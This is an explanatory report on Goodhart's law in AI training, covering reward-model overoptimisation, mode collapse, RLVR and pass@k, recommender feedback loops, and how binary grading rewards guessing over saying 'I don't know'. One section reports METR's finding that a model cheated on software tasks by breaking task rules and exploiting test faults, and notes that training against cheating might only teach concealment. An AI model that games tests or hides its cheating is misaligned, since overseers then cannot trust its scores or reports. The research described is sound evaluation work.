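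### Dropping the assumption of independence

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examine what happens when errors depend on the goal in less contrived ways. They begin with normal distributions and assume that true values vary more than errors do. If the variances are, for example, 1 and 0.25, and errors are independent of true values, an option that scores 5 is worth 4 on average. If better options tend to have higher errors, with a correlation of 0.5, the same score is worth about 3.6, because error makes up more of it. If better options tend to have lower errors, with a correlation of −0.5, it is worth 5, because the metric understates good options and an option has to be very good to score 5.

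In all three cases a higher score still means a better option on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, because the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the metric among the top scorers fades to zero. The correlation fades because scores within a very select group are so close together that their order barely indicates which option is better, but the group as a whole is still better than a less select one.

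The result is much worse in the heavy-tailed example, where the goal cannot fall below 0, the errors follow a power law, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. As selection tightens, the expected goal approaches 0, the worst possible value. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, whereas with independent errors, heavier tails made things worse. Doubling the minimum score divides the expected goal by 4 when the power law has an exponent of 3, and by 8 when the exponent is 4.

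This is one constructed example, so it doesn't establish that dependent errors usually cause harm, but it does show that engineers cannot judge a metric safe from the tail of its errors alone. They would also need to know which options the errors favour, and Majka and El-Mhamdi note that in practice one can observe neither the goal nor the error directly.

### An experiment with a stand-in for human judges

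Researchers can observe the true goal in an experiment if they choose it themselves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models as proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

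They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the table of options above. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy score to change the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same answers. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

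The proxy score went on rising in both cases, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α is how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β is how strongly the harm builds up. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score is about 0.9 with 10 answers, peaks at 1.25 with around 1,400, and falls to about 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers and only then tested it at 60,000, so its success there was a genuine prediction.

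Larger reward models had a lower β, so they withstood optimisation better. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not overoptimise more, since its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Regressional Goodhart, in its simple form with normal errors, cannot produce the fall in the gold score, because under the variance formula given earlier a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. They concede that errors with a different distribution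 could also be responsible. The heavy-tail results make that a serious possibility, and the experiment does not settle whether they were.

The experiment uses a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgment. It therefore measures the gap between a small reward model and the large one, but not any gap between the large one and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

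### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the divergence allowed and M is now the number of comparisons, the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{ln M, K})

The logarithm arises for the same reason as the optimiser's curse. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and provides no information about the rest, so training can do no better than find the best of those 2M. The largest of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once K exceeds ln M, moving further from the original model adds nothing, because the data cannot show which direction is better.

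Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. It implies that going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 11 per cent, and that doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Their theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, and it sets a ceiling on the gain but does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. It also does not establish how well either gold model represents human judgement.

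The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline under direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on the comparisons. However, the survey's claim that the curves of Gao and colleagues prove Goodhart's law is too strong, because the curves show the pattern in only one family of models with an artificial judge.

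Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the breaking point in advance, that strong Goodhart failure is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that a principled limit on optimisation is therefore necessary. The successful prediction at 60,000 answers does not refute the first claim, because it relied on gold scores, which no developer has for human goals. A developer can pay people to check samples during training, but this detects a decline only if they can recognise it. The claim about the default is weaker because, mathematically, the outcome depends on tails and on dependence, and they report no measurements of either in real systems.

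### A test score that depends on the scoring rule

Errors can also grow because the system under test finds ways to score without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem in June when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task or exploiting faults in the test instead of solving the problem as intended.

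| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, even though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is almost seven working weeks. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

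Averaging more runs would reduce random noise, but it would not fix this error, which comes from what the model does. The case is closest to causal or adversarial Goodhart, though the reason the model cheated cannot be determined from the scores alone, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. METR instead judged the model's abilities from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

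METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, and said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it. The rate of detected cheating is also a proxy. If developers trained a model until that rate fell, the model might cheat less or might only hide it better, and the rate would look the same in both cases.

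## Does optimisation make a system's behaviour narrower?

Maximising a metric can make a system's behaviour narrower even when the metric has no errors. Suppose a chatbot knows three bedtime stories, and an accurate score rates them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. If the chatbot tells the first two equally often, it averages 0.95. It can average 1.0 only by telling the first story every night. A chatbot that maximises its average score will therefore drop the second story, and would do so even if that story scored 0.999.

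The score rates each story separately. A child who has heard the first story forty times would probably prefer another, but variety depends on the stories told across all the nights, so a score for one story can't measure it.

### Ten films for one viewer

Harald Steck raised this problem for recommender systems, with an example that *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) analyses. A user watches romances 70 per cent of the time and action films the other 30 per cent. A film picked at random from a list of ten romances matches what the user wants 70 per cent of the time. If the list has seven romances and three action films, the figure falls to 58 per cent, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A system that maximises accuracy will therefore recommend ten romances, and on three evenings in ten the user will find nothing they want.

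Steck proposed that a list should contain genres in the same proportions as the user's viewing. He called such a list calibrated, although in most of AI the word refers to whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy. Most researchers have followed him in measuring the mismatch with the KL divergence, according to *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey:

Σ p(g) ln(p(g) / q(g))

Here p(g) is the share of genre g in the user's history, q(g) is its share of the list, and the sum covers all genres. For this user, the divergence is 0 if three of the ten films are action films, 0.03 if two are, and 0.15 if one is. If none are, it is infinite, so the measure penalises leaving out a minority genre completely far more than reducing its share.

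A list can also become proportional to a user's tastes without a separate rule. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* shows this for a user who will watch only one film. Films in the genre the user wants that evening vary in value, following an exponential distribution, and all other films are worth nothing. If the average value is 1, the best of n suitable films is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average. If the user has a 70% chance of wanting a romance and a 30% chance of wanting an action film, a tenth romance adds only 0.7 × 1/10, or 0.07, to the list's expected value, whereas a first action film adds 0.3. Ten romances have an expected value of 2.05. Seven romances and three action films have an expected value of 2.37, the highest for any combination of ten films.

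This system still maximises a single number, which is now the value of the best film on the list. Accuracy gives every film equal weight, including nine that the user will never watch. The exact match with 70 and 30 depends on the exponential distribution, but the reason for variety is more general. Once a list contains several good romances, another one is unlikely to improve the evening.

### How reward training narrows a language model

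Reward training puts a similar pressure on a language model, and developers usually oppose it with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the reference model. A small β means a weak penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof of where this leads if training finds the true maximum:

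π_new(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of an answer y is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r(y), then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model tells the three stories with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are again 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36, 0.3 × e^0.9 = 0.74 and 0.2 × e^0.8 = 0.45. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18, so little has changed. The table repeats the calculation for weaker penalties. Its last column gives the effective number of stories, meaning how many equally likely stories would provide the same variety. (It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are.)

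| Penalty | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Average reward | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 2.8 |
| β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 2.3 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

When β falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the average reward rises by less than 4 per cent, while the second story goes from appearing about one night in four to one night in 13.

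Mode collapse occurs when a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents this because every answer that was possible before training keeps some probability. That is mathematically correct, but with β = 0.01 the second story appears only about once in 37,000 nights.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising average reward. The penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that an outcome earns less as it becomes more common. Without a penalty, this makes probabilities proportional to the original rewards, and the stories end up with probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. This method suits bedtime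 stories better than medical questions, where an answer with half the reward of the best one would still appear half as often as the best one.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

The formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio. If raters scored equally good stories equally, reward training would not make the choice among them any narrower. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 conference submission, argues that raters do not do this, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. It models the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typical text:

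r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

A positive α means that, of two equally good answers, the one the reference model was more likely to give gets the higher reward. (The full equation also has a noise term.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "proportional to". An exponent above 1 makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Let the three stories now be equally good, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, so that γ is 6. Their probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004, for no reason except that the first was already the most common.

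*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more typical responses tended to be rated more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which of two base models (models trained only to predict text) was used to measure typicality. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clearly written response may be both more typical and more helpful, in which case part of the bonus is deserved. The estimates also use likelihood per token (a word or part of one), whereas the formula uses the likelihood of the whole response. The results are evidence that raters favour typical text, but they don't determine how much this preference narrows a model.

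Some narrowness comes from the examples a model learns from. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. It also cites Liu's finding that diversity survived training on example answers but fell under direct preference optimisation. After the latter, all the answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, though this could be an improvement because the test asks factual questions that invite common misconceptions.

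According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a model trained on examples can end up either less or more diverse than the text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Do chatbots all give the same answer?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and each model answered each request 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts that mean nearly the same have a similarity score close to 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries,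 used several identical phrases when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they don't share a topic, and Jiang and colleagues offer this figure only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the original experiment's data. They used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61 per cent of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers do repeat ideas, but much of their similarity comes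 from responding to the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but that figure includes answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave just one, it was 1.9.

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might often choose that metaphor too, though nobody knows how often. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers online, but suspected that chatbots had written most of them and left them out of the comparison. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

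Neither study isolates the effect of optimisation, which would require the same model before and after training. *Verbalized Sampling* does compare stages of training, and finds that the later ones reduce diversity. It also tests a way to get some of it back. Instead of asking for a joke, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each. On a diversity scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the answers have nothing in common, the prompts compare as follows:

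| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Ask for a list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Ask for a list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Human raters also found the third set of answers the most varied. For jokes, however, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for every answer, and sometimes did worse.

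A list helps because the model can take its earlier answers into account, which it cannot do across separate conversations. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines prompts that ask a model to pick among options with equal probability. Models trained to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. On some prompts, that option was over a million times as likely as the alternative (a gap of more than 14 on a natural-log scale). Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, cannot close a gap that large within the limits providers allow.

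Other changes to the prompt's wording also help. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not check whether the new metaphors were any good.

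### Fewer mistakes, fewer solvable problems?

Narrowing can be a problem even in mathematics and programming, where a right answer stays right however often the model repeats it, because a model that always tries the same method will fail wherever that method fails. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

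Suppose a model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. Training raises A to 90 per cent and lowers B to 0. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 per cent. If the model gets several attempts and one success is enough, the original model has the higher average from seven attempts onwards. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

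Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than the trained one with 128 attempts.

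With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, an easier set. The original model produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not give it fundamentally new ways to reason. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about arithmetic, where training changed the probabilities of the model's outputs but not how it represents reasoning errors internally.

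*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) summarises several objections to this reading. Wen and colleagues argue that RLVR does improve the reasoning itself, and that the improvement shows when one counts only attempts with valid steps. Liu and colleagues argue that longer training across varied subjects extends what a model can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a way to reconcile Liu's result with Yue's. Roughly, the original model must overtake the trained one if training lowers the success rate across a range of very hard problems that the original model occasionally solved. If training does not lower the success rate on those problems, the original model does not overtake the trained one.

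*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the loss comes from training for too long on problems the model can already solve. During training, a model typically tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds once, its success rate is probably around one in eight. At that rate, the chance of 256 failures in a row is about 1 in 700 trillion. Further training on the problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it still makes the model favour the solutions it already finds most often.

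They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems 20 times over. From the fifth round to the twentieth, its average success on two harder benchmarks changed as follows:

| Measure | After round 5 | After round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The last 15 rounds raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered the other measure by 4.6. Stopping early would have avoided most of that drop and left single-attempt accuracy almost as high.

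Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more problems stopped being solvable. These gains may not show new ability, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Their experiment is more persuasive, because training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. RLVR therefore does not have to shrink the range of problems a model can solve, at least in a model of this size.

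### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

A recommender system can also become narrower because it influences the data it learns from. Suppose two films are equally good, and the first has 51 plays and the second 49. The software puts the more popular one at the top of the page, where it attracts 70 per cent of the plays. After another 1,000 plays, the first film has 751 and the second 349. Viewers now appear to prefer the first film by about two to one, although most of the difference comes from its position.

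Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated a feedback loop of this kind in 2018 and found that it made users' behaviour more alike without making them better off. In a simulation, researchers decide how users choose and how the software learns, so the result shows only that this can happen.

Field evidence is mixed. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) cite work by Salganik and colleagues in which information about popularity could help the most popular products gain share, and a Spotify experiment in which personal recommendations spread listening over more of the catalogue. They then report a much larger experiment at Netflix, where they all worked. For 60 days in early 2025, one group of subscribers kept the recommender unchanged, while another received every improvement engineers released. The two groups totalled 8.56 million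 subscribers.

Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of all titles' squared shares. Ten equally popular titles give an index of 0.1. If one title has 55 per cent of the plays and nine others have 5 per cent each, the index is 0.325. The improvements lowered the index by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and by 1.2 per cent for plays. The top 5 per cent of titles lost share, mostly to moderately popular ones, while the less popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. Viewing time rose by 0.37 per cent.

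No change in the bundle was meant to promote moderately popular titles. Engineers were still optimising for engagement signals, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, as proxies for whether people stay subscribed. Aridor and colleagues attribute the result to how much data each title has. When a recommender has weak evidence about a viewer's taste, its best option is to suggest something most people like. Better software needs fewer records to learn that a particular viewer would enjoy a less famous film, though the most obscure titles still have too few. The recommendations had been narrow partly because the system had poor information, so a more capable optimiser made them less narrow.

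The experiment is strong evidence about whether improving an already sophisticated recommender concentrates viewing. It did not compare recommendations with no recommendations. Earlier versions had also influenced both groups' viewing for years, so the experiment cannot show how far feedback had already narrowed what people watch. The match between viewers and titles did not clearly improve. Subscribers finished more titles but gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of their plays, perhaps because they were trying films they would otherwise have skipped.

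### One person's range and everyone's range

Variety across all users can change differently from variety for each user. For example, four viewers might each divide their time equally among comedy, horror, romance and documentaries until a recommender steers each of them to only one genre, different for each viewer. Each viewer's range shrinks from four genres to one, but each genre still has a quarter of all viewing, so a diversity index for the whole site would not change. Conversely, if four people who each watch a different single genre all start to follow the same mixed list, each person's range grows, but their viewing becomes identical.

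At Netflix, viewing spread out across subscribers. The average subscriber also played 1.2 per cent more distinct titles, so individual viewing did not become narrower by the available measure. However, someone can watch more titles that are all much alike, which this measure would not detect.

Doshi and Hauser, cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that AI assistance can improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar to one another. Each writer may be satisfied with the help, and only someone who reads many of the stories would notice the similarity. If the models are alike, as *Artificial Hivemind* suggests, switching to another company's chatbot may not make the stories much more varied. Similarly, when many institutions use one algorithm to judge people, they may all turn down the same person.

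### When narrowing helps

A narrower system is often what people need. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants the same correct figure every time. A student who asks only once for the answer to an equation is better off with the trained model in Yue's experiments, because it is right more often on the first attempt.

Variety is more valuable when someone can choose among the results. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, finds that the damage is concentrated in problems the original model solved only occasionally. Repeated attempts at these problems are worthwhile if a program can pick out the correct one. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally right is therefore useful to a software team with good automatic tests, but not to a student who is unable to check its answers.

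The reward formula suggests how a developer might remove bad answers without losing good ones. Suppose the reference probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0, so the third answer is wrong. With β = 0.2, the wrong answer falls from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, while the second answer, nearly as good as the first, only falls from 30 to 27 per cent. With β = 0.05, the second answer drops to about 7.5 per cent and accuracy barely improves. So β should be large compared with the differences among good answers and small compared with their lead over bad ones. This is difficult when developers use one β for every prompt, because a reward gap of 0.1 may reflect a matter of taste in a bedtime story but a serious error in a drug dose.

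## Why do systems trained on one score hide their uncertainty?

A nurse who asks a chatbot for a drug's maximum dose needs to know if the chatbot has only a rough idea of it. But most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same score as a dangerous mistake. Developers who train or select models by such a score therefore don't reward them for admitting doubt.

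### When is a guess worth making?

Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average and declining to answer earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. For example, suppose two models are asked for the birthdays of 3,650 strangers and have no information about them. A model that picks dates at random scores about 10 points and makes about 3,640 false statements, while a model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0.

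Charging for errors changes this. If an error costs L points, the average value of answering is

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set the cost at

L = t/(1 − t)

If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer the model is 60 per cent confident in then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model does better to abstain.

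| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Value of answering at 60% confidence | Value of answering at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) credits the threshold rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. A decision system can use the same rule to pass doubtful cases to a person.

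### Where false answers come from

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of development. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even if every document is true.

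The proof turns the model into a true-or-false classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false answers. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid answers and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right overall level. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

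For example, if a person never appears in the documents, the best a model can do for their birthday is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong about the half of the mixture made up of true dates. Doubling that error rate gives 1, and subtracting |V|/|E|, which is 1/364, gives a minimum error rate of 363/364 for the model, so nearly every date it produces must be wrong.

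One can estimate how many facts a collection of documents lacks by counting those that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It should make few mistakes about national capitals, which appear very often.

Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The bound also does not explain every kind of error. Models often invent references, even though most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks being poor substitutes for a database.

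### Why the guessing persists

The later stage, post-training, includes reward training and is supposed to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests make this harder. They looked at ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

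Their journal article offers a striking comparison. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA test:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

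The last column is correct minus wrong answers, per 100 questions. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it gave more than three times as many false answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent correct and o4-mini got 20.2. GPT-5-mini's earlier, lower accuracy had come from abstaining.

The argument has limits. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that it is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where a random pick among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, than for open questions, where a model needs some knowledge to gain anything by guessing. Changing a benchmark alters the training reward directly only if developers train on that benchmark. Otherwise, the change works by influencing which model they release. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the 2025 paper names both missing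 knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them by experiment. The proof shows that guessing raises a model's expected score, but not that this is why models guess.

One measurement suggests that incentives only partly explain how models handle uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that an open model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained when its confidence fell below about 39 per cent, though it had been given no instruction about thresholds. A model that only maximised accuracy would never abstain. Gemma behaved roughly as if a correct answer earned one point and an error lost 0.6, which is more cautious than binary grading encourages but far too bold for questions about drug doses.

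### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues would keep the existing benchmarks but state the scoring rule in each question, such as that an error loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the journal version corrects it.) A model can then guess in an exam and abstain where mistakes matter. If the penalty were left unstated, developers would have to agree on how cautious a model should be in general, and there is no reason to expect them to.

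To test the idea, they gave SimpleQA to four leading models released in 2025, with and without a simple safeguard. The safeguard has a model answer twice, then asks the same model whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Without a stated rule, the results were as follows (the error rates are worked out from the published scores):

| Model | Correct, without safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
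|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it would have lowered every model's score on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty from 0 to 9. At a penalty of 0, it selected the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

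Stating the penalty also helped on its own, raising GPT-5's average score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. The proposal therefore gives developers a reason to fix overconfidence and a way to detect it, but they still have to do most of the fixing themselves.

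The researchers acknowledge that people do not normally attach a scoring rule to their questions, so a model that behaves well under a stated rule might still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary request. *I-CALM* (2026) studies one workaround, in which the deployer puts the payoffs in the prompt without changing the model.

### Measuring honest confidence

Abstention is a crude signal, because the nurse still cannot tell how sure the model is when it does answer. A stated probability is more informative if it is calibrated, meaning that claims made with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an early example from medical exam questions. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93 per cent of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55 per cent of the time at a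 similar probability.

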